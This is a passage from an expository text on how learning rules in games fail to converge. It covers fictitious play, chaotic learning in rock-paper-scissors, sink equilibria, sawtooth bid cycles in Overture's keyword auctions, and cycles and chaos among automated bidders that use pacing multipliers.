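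Biggar and Papadimitriou turn this into a test for any cycle in any finite game. A matrix describes how each step of the cycle changes the players' accumulated scores. The product of these matrices gives the effect of one full cycle, and its largest eigenvalue is the factor by which the leads grow. This factor is 1 for a cycle of four cells that supports a mixed equilibrium, but greater than 1 for a stable cycle, so the runs in a stable cycle lengthen as they do in Shapley's game. Biggar and Papadimitriou also credit Krishna and Sjöström with proving that in two-player games with an equilibrium in which every choice has positive probability, the averages cannot converge if play follows a repeating cycle of more than four cells.

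Shapley thought fictitious play could fail only in a game with elements of both coordination and competition. Chaser and Runner compete for the coin, but both want to avoid the three cells where neither gets it.

### Instability can pay both players

Play under this rule never visits those three cells, so one of the players earns a coin in every round. Their average earnings therefore add up to 1, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium, where each earns 1/3. After the two laps above, which take 641 rounds, Chaser has earned 257 coins and Runner 384, or 0.40 and 0.60 per round. The split keeps shifting, because whoever earned the coins in the latest run has the advantage, but in the long run neither player's average falls below about 0.41, so both do better than at equilibrium.

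Other games have a larger gap between earnings on the cycle and earnings at equilibrium. Jordan constructed a game with three players, each with two choices, in which learning also ends up on a cycle of six cells. Kleinberg and colleagues later studied a family of payoffs for that game, and Biggar and Papadimitriou report that earnings on the cycle can exceed those at equilibrium by an arbitrarily large amount. Designers therefore should not always want learning to converge to equilibrium.

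### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Chaser's best fixed choice over the 641 rounds was A, which would have earned 263 coins, so Chaser's regret is only 6. Runner's is also 6. Fictitious play has no regret guarantee against an arbitrary opponent, but in this game both players' regret per round goes to zero while their average play keeps changing.

Low regret for every player does imply something about the record of play as a whole. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of choices in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed choice. If σ is the distribution and $u_i$ is player *i*'s payoff, the condition is

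$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\,[u_i(a)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\,[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})] \quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every fixed choice } a_i',$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' choices. Unlike in a mixed equilibrium, the players' choices may be correlated, as they are when Chaser and Runner move around the cycle together. When all the players are no-regret learners, the frequencies with which they play each combination approach the set of such distributions.

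In Shapley's game, this set is very large. Suppose the distribution puts a total probability *p* on the three cells that pay Chaser and 1 − *p* on the three that pay Runner, spread evenly within each group. On average, Chaser earns *p* and Runner earns 1 − *p*, while any fixed choice would earn either of them 1/3. The condition therefore holds for every *p* from 1/3 to 2/3. If the distribution also puts some probability on the mixed equilibrium, the players can receive any pair of average payoffs in which each gets at least 1/3 and the total is at most 1.

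The payoff table already implies those limits, because each player can secure 1/3 by mixing evenly and no cell pays more than 1 in total. Knowing that the players have no regret therefore adds nothing about their earnings. It also doesn't reveal whether the frequencies will settle or in what order the players will visit the cells. No regret is more informative in zero-sum games, where it implies that each player's average policy must approach an equilibrium policy.

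### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

An outsider could forecast Shapley's cycle quite easily, since both the order of the cells and the growth of the runs are regular. Other learners follow paths that are much harder to forecast. The standard measure is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which two paths that start extremely close together separate. If the initial gap is *d*(0), the gap after time *t* is roughly

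$$d(t) \approx d(0)\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

A positive exponent λ means small errors grow exponentially, and *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) notes that a larger exponent makes the system less predictable.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, computed these exponents for two learners playing rock-paper-scissors under the replicator equation. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. In a tie, one player gains ε and the other loses ε, so the game remains zero-sum. When ε was zero, the learners followed regular paths around the equilibrium. When it was 0.25, three of the five starting points in their table gave chaotic paths, and when it was 0.5, four did.

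The largest exponent at ε = 0.25 was 0.049, so a small gap between two paths doubles about every 14 units of time. An error of one in a million would take about 280 units to grow as large as the policies. Chaotic and regular paths also lie close together. At ε = 0.5, the path was chaotic when the first player initially chose paper 4% of the time and regular when it initially chose paper 5% of the time.

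Despite the chaos, each player's average payoff in the long run is its equilibrium payoff. The payoff at any given moment can be well above or below that, so a risk-averse player would prefer the equilibrium. Sato and colleagues also argue that chaos could help to keep learners away from equilibrium, because an opponent with even a crude ability to extrapolate can exploit a policy that moves in a regular pattern. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will therefore either reach the equilibrium or become chaotic.

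Chaos doesn't prevent exploitation over short periods. With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.049, an opponent who knows the policies to within 1% could still forecast them for tens of time units.

Chaos appears to be more common in larger games. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two learners with 50 choices each in games with random payoffs. The policies settled, cycled or became chaotic, depending on the learning rule and the payoffs. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that in random games with many choices, the range of settings for which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. Real markets or contests may have more structure than these random games.

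### How fast the players learn

Pangallo and colleagues concluded that, in games with two choices per player, learning fails to converge when the payoffs contain a cycle of best responses and the players adapt quickly enough. Their learners resemble the multiplicative-weights programs of the previous section, except that they also discount their accumulated scores by a fraction α each round.

In matching pennies, we can work out the threshold directly. Close to the equilibrium, one round multiplies the squared distance from it, measured in log-odds, by

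$$(1-\alpha)^2 + h^2,$$

where *h* is the step size. Forgetting pulls the players inwards and reacting to each other pushes them outwards. Without forgetting, the factor is always greater than 1, which gives the outward spiral described earlier. With the step size of 0.5 from that example, the programs settle if they forget more than about 13.4% of their scores per round.

When learning did not settle, Pangallo and colleagues found both regular cycles and chaos. Chaos was more frequent when the payoffs were large and one choice had an advantage over the other. As the researchers varied the rate of forgetting, behaviour alternated between chaotic and regular. In simulations where the learners saw only each other's actual moves, this fine alternation became less distinct, but chaos still occurred when forgetting was slow.

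Learning is much easier in games without a cycle of best responses. These include every symmetric two-by-two game, where both players face the same payoff table. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2 × 2 Games* (Wang, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplicative weights with a suitable fixed step size converges in all such games from any starting point.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

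These examples all involve particular learning rules, but three general results limit what a better rule could achieve.

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem from the first section, published in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), shows that no learning rule reaches equilibrium in every game if players adjust their policies smoothly in response to current play and don't know each other's payoffs. The theorem still allows such rules to work in an important class of games, such as zero-sum games, and it doesn't cover players who remember past rounds and experiment at random.

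Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove (2023) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* that, for some games, no continuous rule for turning the players' current policies into their next ones leads to equilibrium from every starting point, even if the rule can use everybody's payoffs. The games in that proof are degenerate, meaning that a tiny change to the payoffs would destroy the property the proof relies on. A second result, about reaching approximate equilibria with a sufficiently small error, covers a non-negligible set of games. Neither result rules out a rule that succeeds from almost every starting point.

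The third limit concerns time. Finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players, as Chen and Deng proved in 2006. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, which can be found by following a path that may be exponentially long. Nobody knows a fast method for solving all of them. If some learning rule took every game to equilibrium in a modest number of easily computed steps, simulating it would be such a method. The hardness result is therefore strong evidence that no such rule exists. It doesn't rule out learners that reach equilibrium slowly, or that reach it quickly in the games people actually play. In zero-sum games, for instance, standard optimisation methods find an equilibrium quickly.

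### Sink equilibria as a replacement prediction

If learners often don't reach an equilibrium, we need another way to describe where they end up. Goemans and colleagues proposed one, the sink equilibrium. To define it, we draw a point for every combination of fixed choices, and an arrow from one combination to another whenever a single player can make that change without lowering their own payoff. A sink equilibrium is a group of combinations in which arrows lead from each member to every other, directly or through other members, and no arrow leads out of the group. A pure equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with only one member if any player who changed their choice alone would do worse.

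Shapley's general version of the game avoids ties by making the three cells where neither player scores slightly worse for both. The arrows then lead out of those cells and around the other six, which form the only sink. Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that any sink consisting of a single cycle, as this one does, is stable under both fictitious play and the replicator equation. The result depends only on the directions of the arrows, so it still holds if the payoffs change but each player's ranking of the options does not.

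An attractor is a set of policies that draws in learners who start nearby and keeps them there. Earlier work had shown that every attractor of the replicator equation corresponds to at least one sink equilibrium, and researchers conjectured that it corresponds to exactly one. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved this for games with two players and with more. Their counterexamples contain a "local source", a point inside the sink that pushes nearby learners away. They also found that the conjecture holds in two-player games whose arrows satisfy a condition called pseudoconvexity, as they do in zero-sum games.

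Even where the match holds, the prediction may be vague. In matching pennies, the sink contains all four cells, so the prediction doesn't rule out any combination of moves.

### Chaos in a game with a pure equilibrium

The unstable games so far have had no pure equilibrium, but having one doesn't guarantee that learners will find it. Foster and Young's *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* gives examples where fictitious play fails to converge even though the players want to coordinate. Learning rules that gradually forget the past and include small random errors did better.

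In a congestion game, a large population of drivers might choose between two roads, each with a cost proportional to the number of drivers on it. If cost rises faster on the first road, the two costs might be equal when 30% of drivers take it. That split is an equilibrium even if each driver takes the same road every time, and it also gives the lowest total cost.

*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) studies such drivers when all of them learn by multiplicative weights. In the simplest version, the drivers are identical, and the log-odds of taking the first road change each day by −*a*(*x* − 0.3), where *x* is the share of drivers who took it that day and *a* is the speed of learning. With *a* = 5, a starting share of 35% goes to 29.5% and then 30.0%. With *a* = 20, the same starting share goes to 17%, 75%, 0.04%,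 14% and 81%, because the drivers all respond at once to the previous day's congestion and overshoot.

Bielawski and colleagues proved that the population settles if everyone learns slowly enough. It becomes chaotic if the two roads have different cost functions and everyone learns fast enough, even when the drivers start with different habits and learn at different speeds. The average share of drivers on each road still converges to its equilibrium value because, much as in matching pennies, a lasting imbalance would push the log-odds in one direction indefinitely.

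The average cost of each road also converges to its equilibrium value, but the average cost per driver is higher than at equilibrium because more drivers use a road on the days when its cost is high. The extra cost is proportional to the variance of the share. In the 30% example, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points raises the average cost per driver by about 19%. Instability therefore hurts the population here, whereas it benefited both players in Shapley's game. More chaos doesn't always raise the cost, though, since some chaotic trajectories in the simulations by Bielawski and colleagues had lower costs than regular cycles.

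The chaos theorem depends on fixed learning rates. If the drivers reduce their learning rates over time so that their regret per round vanishes, earlier results guarantee that traffic is close to equilibrium on almost every day.

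## Keyword auctions at Overture, 2002–2003

The examples so far come from theory and simulation. Search advertising provides a record of real bidders, many of them using software, in a game without a pure equilibrium. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) describes how Overture, then called GoTo, began to auction the advertising space next to search results in 1997. Advertisers bid a price per click for each keyword. When a user searched for that keyword, the page listed the ads from the highest bid to the lowest. Advertisers paid their own bid for each click, which made this a first-price auction. They could see each other's bids and change their own at any time.

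Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, studied a year of bids on Overture. Some advertisers apparently used a program that bid for them, and told it only the most they would pay for a click. The program raised the bid one cent at a time to gain the highest position it could within that limit, and cut the bid whenever it could without losing a position. If an advertiser was paying $0.80 for first place and the next bid was $0.60, the program cut its bid to $0.61.

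### One tooth of the sawtooth

Edelman and Ostrovsky give an example with two advertisers, A and B. A click is worth $0.60 to A and $0.80 to B, and the minimum bid is $0.05. The table starts just after B has outbid A.

| Move | A's bid | B's bid | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0.60 | $0.61 | B |
| A can't profitably go higher, so it drops to the minimum | $0.05 | $0.61 | B |
| B cuts its bid and stays on top | $0.05 | $0.06 | B |
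| A outbids B by a cent | $0.07 | $0.06 | A |
| B outbids A by a cent | $0.07 | $0.08 | B |
| … 52 more one-cent raises | $0.59 | $0.60 | B |
| A drops again | $0.05 | $0.60 | B |
| B follows | $0.05 | $0.06 | B |

Edelman and Ostrovsky found that, for most keywords and most of the year, bids rose slowly and fell suddenly in a sawtooth pattern. When a third advertiser was present, whichever of the top two stopped outbidding the other lowered its bid to one cent above the third advertiser's bid instead of to the minimum.

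### Why no pair of fixed bids lasts

There is no pure equilibrium because, whatever the two bids are, at least one advertiser has a reason to change its own. If the bids differ, the advertiser in second place should pay as little as possible, so it drops to the $0.05 minimum, and the one in first place then needs to bid only $0.06. But the lower advertiser can then take first place for $0.07. If the bids are equal, at least one advertiser does better by adding a cent or dropping to the minimum.

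This argument holds only if first place attracts noticeably more clicks than second. Edelman and Ostrovsky use an industry estimate that an ad in second place attracts 77.7% as many clicks as it would in first. If the figure were above about 96.4%, A would not pay two extra cents per click to move up, and both advertisers could stay at or near the minimum. Zhang and Feng (2005) reach the same conclusion in *Price Cycles in Online Advertising Auctions*, using a model where two advertisers take turns bidding and look ahead.

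In their model, cycles also disappear when the advertisers' values are far apart. Suppose a click is worth $30 to one advertiser and $1 to the other, and second place attracts 70% as many clicks as first. By always bidding $1, the first advertiser keeps the top position and earns $29 per click. In second place at the minimum price, it would earn only about $21 for every click the top ad received. The rival drops to the minimum bid, and the leader could then cut its own bid, so these bids are not an equilibrium of a single round. The leader keeps bidding $1 because a cut would restart the contest.

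Bids in the table climb to $0.60 because the software's rule was to take the best position the advertiser could afford. An advertiser seeking only immediate profit would stop competing for first place much sooner. For every 100 clicks on the top ad, A can earn about $42.70 by staying in second place at $0.05. It earns more than that in first place only while its bid is below about $0.17. With two such advertisers, the bids still cycle, but between $0.05 and $0.18.

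The game does have a mixed equilibrium. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) derives it for an auction with two positions and two bidders. If second place attracts half as many clicks and bids can start at zero, neither A nor B ever bids more than $0.30, and B bids below $0.20 half the time. In simulations with regret-minimising programs, the bids of the advertiser with the higher value followed the equilibrium distribution. But the other advertiser's bids moved almost in step with them, whereas in equilibrium the two would be independent. As in Shapley's game, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

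The problem arose partly because an advertiser gave one price per click for all positions, so it couldn't pay the minimum for second place without also lowering its bid for first. *A Dynamic Axiomatic Approach to First-Price Auctions* (Hoy, Jain and Wilkens, 2013) shows that a pure equilibrium would have existed if advertisers could have bid a different price for each position. The lower-placed advertiser could then have kept a competitive bid on first place, which would have stopped the leader from cutting its own bid.

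### What the cycles cost

Edelman and Ostrovsky illustrate the loss of revenue with a simpler example that has one position. They assume that bids climb from the minimum to the lower advertiser's value and then start again, spending equal time at each step. With the numbers above, the average price is about $0.33. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the next-highest bid, B would pay $0.60.

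With one position, however, the bids need not cycle. The loser gets no clicks and pays nothing, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid. If A stays at $0.60 and B at $0.61, neither can do better by changing its bid, and the seller earns slightly more than in the second-price auction. The example therefore assumes the cycling that causes the loss. Learning programs also tend to settle in first-price auctions for a single item, and *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) sets out to explain why.

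For their empirical estimate, Edelman and Ostrovsky compared Overture's auction with Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) pricing. Under VCG, each advertiser states what a click is worth to it, and the search engine assigns positions to maximise the total stated value. Each then pays the value the others lose because it takes part. Edelman and colleagues give an example with three advertisers, who value a click at $10, $4 and $2, and two positions that attract 200 and 100 clicks per hour. Without the first advertiser, the second would move up and gain 100 clicks worth $400, and the third would gain 100 clicks worth $200. The first advertiser therefore pays $600 per hour, or $3 per click. Its bid affects its position but not the price of that position, so it has no reason to misstate its value.

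Yahoo supplied every bid in 1,000 top Overture markets from 15 June 2002 to 14 June 2003. Edelman and Ostrovsky used each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value per click that week. They assumed that advertisers would bid these values under VCG and that clicks fell by position at the same rate for every keyword. They divided the simulated VCG revenue for each keyword by Overture's revenue.

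| VCG revenue ÷ Overture revenue | All keywords | Popular keywords (10 or more bidders on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Average by keyword | 0.66 | 1.07 |
| Average by click | 0.76 | 1.09 |
| 10th percentile | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 90th percentile | 0.92 | 1.13 |

The average by keyword treats every keyword as bringing in the same revenue, while the average by click treats every keyword as having the same number of searches and the same click rates. By both averages, VCG would have earned less than Overture's auction across all keywords but more on popular ones. Edelman and Ostrovsky consider the popular keywords more relevant because the number of bidders on valuable keywords was growing.

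VCG predictably raises little revenue when there are few bidders. With only A and B, it would bring in about $21 for every 100 clicks on the top ad. The cycle that climbs to $0.60 would bring in about $58, since both advertisers pay high prices much of the time. The shorter cycle of profit-maximising advertisers would also bring in about $21.

Edelman and Ostrovsky describe all their ratios as lower bounds, because an advertiser's highest bid may be less than a click is worth to it. This strengthens the case that VCG would have raised revenue for popular keywords, but weakens the case that it would have lowered revenue across all keywords. VCG revenue rises roughly in proportion to advertisers' values, so if clicks were worth about 50% more than the highest bids, the average ratio of 0.66 would become about 1. A gap of that size is quite possible, since in the shorter cycle A never bids more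 than $0.17 for a click worth $0.60.

Other parts of the method could bias the ratios in VCG's favor, though. If an advertiser's value changed during the week, its highest bid would overstate its value on the other days. The data also contained no record of payments. According to a footnote, Edelman and Ostrovsky computed Overture's revenue by assuming that each advertiser paid a cent more than the next-highest bid, and that the lowest bidder paid $0.05. Where advertisers paid their full bids, this understates Overture's revenue. A gain of 7% is small enough for such details to matter.

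The cycles also gave first place to the wrong advertiser about half the time. In the example, this wastes less than 2% of the total value of the clicks, because A and B value them fairly similarly and second place is nearly as good as first. A wider gap in values would increase the waste. Advertisers also spent money on bidding software, and differences in its speed could reduce the seller's revenue. Edelman and colleagues suppose that the first of their three advertisers has a fast program while the other two can change their bids only once a day. The second advertiser cannot stay on top, so it bids $2.01, just enough to beat the third. The first then pays only $2.02 per click, and would do so even if clicks were worth far more to the first two advertisers.

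### Second-price rules and the cycles that remained

Google adopted a different rule, the generalised second-price auction, in February 2002, and Overture later followed. Each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one position below, usually plus a cent, so an advertiser can no longer save money by lowering its bid to just above the next one.

This rule gives A and B a pure equilibrium. If B bids $0.80 and A bids $0.17, B pays about $0.17 for first place and prefers that to second place at $0.05. A would have to pay $0.80 to move up, which is more than its value of $0.60 per click. But the rule doesn't make honest bidding optimal. If A bid its full $0.60, B would earn only $0.20 per click in first place and would rather drop to second.

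Edelman and Ostrovsky checked whether the new rules had stabilized the markets. For ten keywords, they recorded the top ad on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes from 23 March to 4 April 2005. The median time before the top ad changed was 14 minutes on both sites, which seems too short for changes in the value of clicks to explain. The results varied widely, and one company held first place for "car rent" on Yahoo throughout.

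The median can also make a market look less stable than it was. In Edelman and Ostrovsky's sequence for "arthritis" on Google, the median is again 14 minutes, yet one site was on top 98% of the time. A rival displaced it seven times, for about seven minutes each. They had no bid data for this period and could not rule out technical causes for the changes.

*Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* (Zhang and Feng, 2011) compares bids on one keyword at Yahoo in 2002, under first-price rules, with bids on one at the Chinese search engine Baidu in 2009, under second-price rules. A statistical model sorted the bids into a rising phase and a collapsing phase. The rising phase lasted about 17 bids at Yahoo and 7 at Baidu, and the collapse lasted about one bid at each. A full cycle took roughly 29 hours at Yahoo and 8 at Baidu.

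They attribute the Baidu cycles to bid jamming. The advertiser in second place pays the same whatever it bids, so it can bid a cent below the leader and raise the leader's price at no cost. If A bids $0.79 against B's $0.80, B keeps only a cent per click and does better by dropping its bid to the minimum. The bids then climb again. This explanation works only if advertisers prefer to hurt a rival when doing so is free, which makes sense if the rival might exhaust its budget and leave first place open.

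In this model the cycle is an equilibrium of the repeated game, because each advertiser anticipates the other's response. Zhang and Feng compare it to matching pennies played in turns and to the price-undercutting cycles discussed in a later section. Their evidence covers only one keyword under each rule, and their statistical model assumes two phases from the start. They found no sign of bids arriving at regular intervals, but they could not rule out automatic bidders. By contrast, Edelman and colleagues cite an analysis by Varian, who found that stable equilibrium bids described Google's prices reasonably well.

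### Feedback in video-ad auctions

First-price auctions have since returned to online advertising. Exchanges that sell display ads began to adopt them in 2017, and the whole industry had switched by 2019, according to *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (Lahaie, Schaeffer and Zhou, 2025). After each auction, the exchanges tell bidders the lowest bid that would have won, to help them adjust.

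This advice is harder to give when several ads share a commercial break. Suppose three advertisers each bid 10 for time in a 30-second break, one with a 30-second ad and two with 15-second ads. The two short ads win with a total of 20. Either of their advertisers could have bid almost nothing and still won, provided the other still bid 10. If the exchange tells both of them so, both cut their bids and the long ad wins the next auction. The exchange then tells them to raise their bids again, and the cycle repeats. A pure equilibrium exists here, for example with bids of just over 5 for each short ad, but bidders who follow the feedback overshoot it.

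Lahaie and colleagues compared this feedback, which they base on VCG prices, with two alternatives, core and bicore feedback. Core feedback limits the combined discounts so that the current winners still win if they all cut their bids at once. Bicore feedback also allows for losers raising their bids at the same time. The researchers simulated 10,000 auctions from an exchange's records, using the recorded bids as the advertisers' values. The simulated bidders followed the advice for up to 20 rounds, which real advertisers might not do. Under VCG feedback, bids cycled in 8.42% of auctions with three bidders, 1.27% with four and 0.17% with five. Under core and bicore feedback, bids never cycled, and over 99% of the auctions settled within the 20 rounds.

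## Automated bidders with spending targets

At Overture, an advertiser's software needed a maximum price for each keyword, but the programs that bid for advertisers today need only a goal and a limit. According to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), the oldest kind tries to get as many clicks as possible within a daily budget. Newer ones look for sales or sign-ups while keeping either the average cost of each below a target or the value of the sales above some multiple of the money spent. The program calculates a separate bid for every search or page view. Some of these programs belong to the platform that runs the auctions and others to outside firms.

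Unlike the game at Overture, this one always has an equilibrium in fixed choices if the auction splits ties in the right way, but the programs can still fail to find it.

### One multiplier for every auction

Suppose an advertiser will pay $2 per sale on average. If the program predicts that a click has a 3% chance of leading to a sale, the click is worth $0.06. The program estimates the value of a click this way in each auction and multiplies every estimate by the same number, the pacing multiplier, to get its bids. With a multiplier of 1.5, it bids $0.09 for that click.

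Most of the research assumes second-price auctions, where the winner pays the next-highest bid. A bidder who wants to maximise value minus payment, with no other limits, can then do no better than bid its value. An advertiser with a return target instead wants as much total value as possible without paying more than that value in total. Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, give an example of a bidder who bids its values and wins two items worth 8 in total for a payment of 7. If it multiplies its bids by 7/6, it also wins an item worth 7 at a price of 8. It overpays for that item, but its total value and total payment are now both 15, so it still meets the target.

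In general, bidder *i* solves

$$\max_{m_i}\ \sum_j v_{ij}\,x_{ij}(m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_i(m)=\sum_j \big(v_{ij}\,x_{ij}(m)-p_{ij}(m)\big)\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the value of item *j* to the bidder, $x_{ij}$ is the share of the item it wins, $p_{ij}$ is what it pays, and *m* is the list of all the bidders' multipliers. A bidder with multiplier $m_i$ wins the items that cost less than $m_i$ times their value, which are the ones with the most value per dollar. When each item is a tiny part of the total, no other way of bidding does better.

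The best multiplier depends on the other bidders, so the program has to search for it. Paes Leme and colleagues study a simple rule:

$$\frac{dm_i}{dt}=U_i(m).$$

The program raises its multiplier while value exceeds payment and lowers it while payment exceeds value. For an advertiser with a budget, the program compares spending with the budget instead. In the models discussed here, such an advertiser maximises value minus payment, so its multiplier never goes above 1. It bids less than its values to make the money last.

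This rule meets the target on average even if the multiplier never settles. Integrating both sides from time 0 to time *T* gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T U_i\,dt=\frac{m_i(T)-m_i(0)}{T}.$$

If the multiplier always stays between 1 and 3, the average shortfall is at most 2/*T*, or 0.02 after 100 units of time, however much the multiplier moves within that range. The averages in matching pennies approached one half for the same reason.

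Advertisers can also check whether a program met its target, because they see how much they spent and how many sales they got. Paes Leme and colleagues suggest that this is one reason such targets are popular. Advertisers can't easily see what a better program would have bought with the same money.

### Ties and the search for an equilibrium

In an equilibrium in fixed multipliers, each bidder bids as high as its target or budget allows, or bids its full values if it has a budget and can afford to. Such an equilibrium can depend on how the auction breaks ties. Suppose the same item is sold every round and is worth $1.00 to one bidder, with a budget of $0.10 per round, and $0.50 to a rival, who has no budget limit and bids $0.50. With a multiplier above 0.5, the first bidder wins every round and spends five times its budget. With a multiplier below 0.5, it wins nothing. The only equilibrium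 is at exactly 0.5, where the bids tie, and the auction has to give the first bidder the item in one round out of five. If the auction tossed a coin, the bidder would spend $0.25 per round on average, which is over its budget.

Aggarwal and colleagues summarize the main existence results. Conitzer and colleagues proved that an equilibrium of this kind always exists for bidders with budgets if the equilibrium also specifies how tied items are split. Li and Tang proved the same for bidders with return targets.

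Chen, Kroer and Kumar showed that finding the equilibrium is PPAD-hard when bidders have budgets, and Li and Tang showed the same for approximate equilibria when bidders have return targets. *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (Yang, Kumar and Kroer, 2026) lists more recent work. For budgets, results continuing into 2026 extend the hardness to approximations within any constant factor. However, two papers from 2026 give exact methods for markets with only a few buyers or only a few goods.

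These results make it unlikely that simple programs reach equilibrium quickly in every market. They don't show what the programs do instead, or whether that costs the advertisers anything.

### Two bidders settle, three can circle

Paes Leme and colleagues begin with two bidders and two items, with the following values:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 1** | 2 | 1 |
| **Bidder 2** | 1 | 2 |

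While each bidder wins the item it values more, the price of that item is the rival's multiplier times 1. The rule therefore becomes $dm_1/dt = 2-m_2$ and $dm_2/dt = 2-m_1$, and the multipliers stay constant when both equal 2. This equilibrium is unstable. If bidder 1's multiplier is slightly higher than bidder 2's, bidder 2 pays more and cuts its multiplier, which lowers bidder 1's price, so bidder 1 raises its own multiplier further. The gap grows at a rate proportional to its size. In the simulations, the slightest difference led to one of two other equilibria, with one multiplier at 2 and the other at 1. The high bidder can then take both items, which are worth 3 to it, for 3.

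The programs do settle, although the starting point determines which of them benefits. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that two bidders always converge, for any number of items, as long as their multipliers don't grow without limit. The proof assumes what they call the smooth limit, in which values vary continuously and exact ties never occur. When a bidder's multiplier is above 1, raising it lowers the bidder's *U*, because each additional item costs more than it is worth. Any patch of starting points therefore shrinks in area over time. A closed loop is impossible because the area inside it would have to stay the same, as it did in matching pennies.

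With three bidders, the space has three dimensions, and a loop can survive even though volumes shrink. In this example, each item interests two of the bidders:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 1** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Bidder 2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Bidder 3** | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each bidder again wins its favourite item, but now bidder 1 sets the price for bidder 2, bidder 2 for bidder 3, and bidder 3 for bidder 1. If bidder 1 raises its multiplier, bidder 2 pays more and lowers its own. Bidder 3 then pays less and raises its multiplier, so bidder 1 pays more and has to lower its multiplier. The equations are $dm_1/dt=2-m_3$, $dm_2/dt=2-m_1$ and $dm_3/dt=2-m_2$, and every multiplier is again 2 at equilibrium. The table shows the exact solution when bidder 1's multiplier starts just above 2.

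| Time | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | $m_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 1.91 | 2.07 | 2.02 |
| 6 | 2.12 | 2.14 | 1.73 |
| 7.26 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

After one lap, bidder 1 is 0.50 above the equilibrium instead of 0.02. This spiral appears even in continuous time, unlike the one in matching pennies, so smaller steps can't remove it.

The equations hold only while each item goes to the bidder who values it most. Once the swings are large enough, bidders begin to win each other's items, which limits how much further the swings can grow. To avoid ties at that point, Paes Leme and colleagues replaced the fixed values with random values drawn from narrow distributions around similar proportions. In their simulations, paths from three random starting points all ended up on the same cycle.

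They then arranged more bidders in rings of this kind. With four bidders, high and low multipliers can alternate around the ring, and the simulated market settled into that pattern. With five bidders, perfect alternation is impossible because two neighbours would both have to be high or both low, and the market cycled. With nine bidders in three linked rings, the market moved in several rhythms at once and never exactly repeated itself.

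The cycles in these rings come from simulations, but the paper also proves that a market can cycle. It shows how to construct a market that exactly reproduces any linear system of differential equations, including one in which two multipliers trace a circle. Other constructed markets behave like networks of logic gates. If three bidders represent switches in a ring, and each switch must be the opposite of the next, no setting satisfies all three, so the market has no stable equilibrium.

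### Markets that imitate a chaotic circuit

An outsider could forecast all of these motions fairly well. In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same bidding rule can also be chaotic. They built markets that imitate Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit and a standard example of chaos.

Three equations describe the circuit, and each of its three changing quantities corresponds to one bidder's multiplier. A higher multiplier raises rivals' prices, so bidders mostly push each other's multipliers down, whereas some of the circuit's quantities push each other up. To reproduce these upward effects, Anagnostides and colleagues added mirror bidders, each with a multiplier that stays close to 3 minus the original bidder's. When the original multiplier rises, the mirror's falls, and anyone who competes with the mirror pays less. The circuit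 also has a nonlinear component, which they reproduced with many items that have reserve prices (minimum prices that the seller sets), spaced so that a rising multiplier gains or loses value at exactly the required rate.

They proved that such a market can match the circuit's rates of change to any desired accuracy. This does not prove that the market is chaotic, because even a small error in the rates can change the long-run motion. They therefore used computation to test for chaos. They estimated a largest Lyapunov exponent of about 0.142, which means that a small gap between two paths doubles about every five units of time. They also checked a geometric condition that Galias had used in 1997 to prove chaos in the circuit itself. Unlike Galias, Anagnostides and colleagues did not rigorously track rounding errors, and they describe their result as strong evidence.

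This market is highly artificial, with mirror bidders and precisely spaced reserve prices. But Chua's circuit stays chaotic over a broad range of component values, and Anagnostides and colleagues argue that the market's chaos is similarly robust. The result matters to theorists even if no real market resembles the circuit, because it rules out any proof that the bidding rule is always predictable.

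Anagnostides and colleagues also found chaos in the much simpler market described above, with two bidders and two items. Here the programs update in rounds, and each multiplies its *m* by $e^{hU}$, where *h* is the step size. If both bidders start with the same multiplier, their multipliers stay equal, and each round changes *m* to $m\,e^{h(2-m)}$.

| Round | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 1.1 | *h* = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
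| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.93 | 2.60 | 3.51 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.34 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.77 | 5.11 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.19 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.90 | 0.74 |
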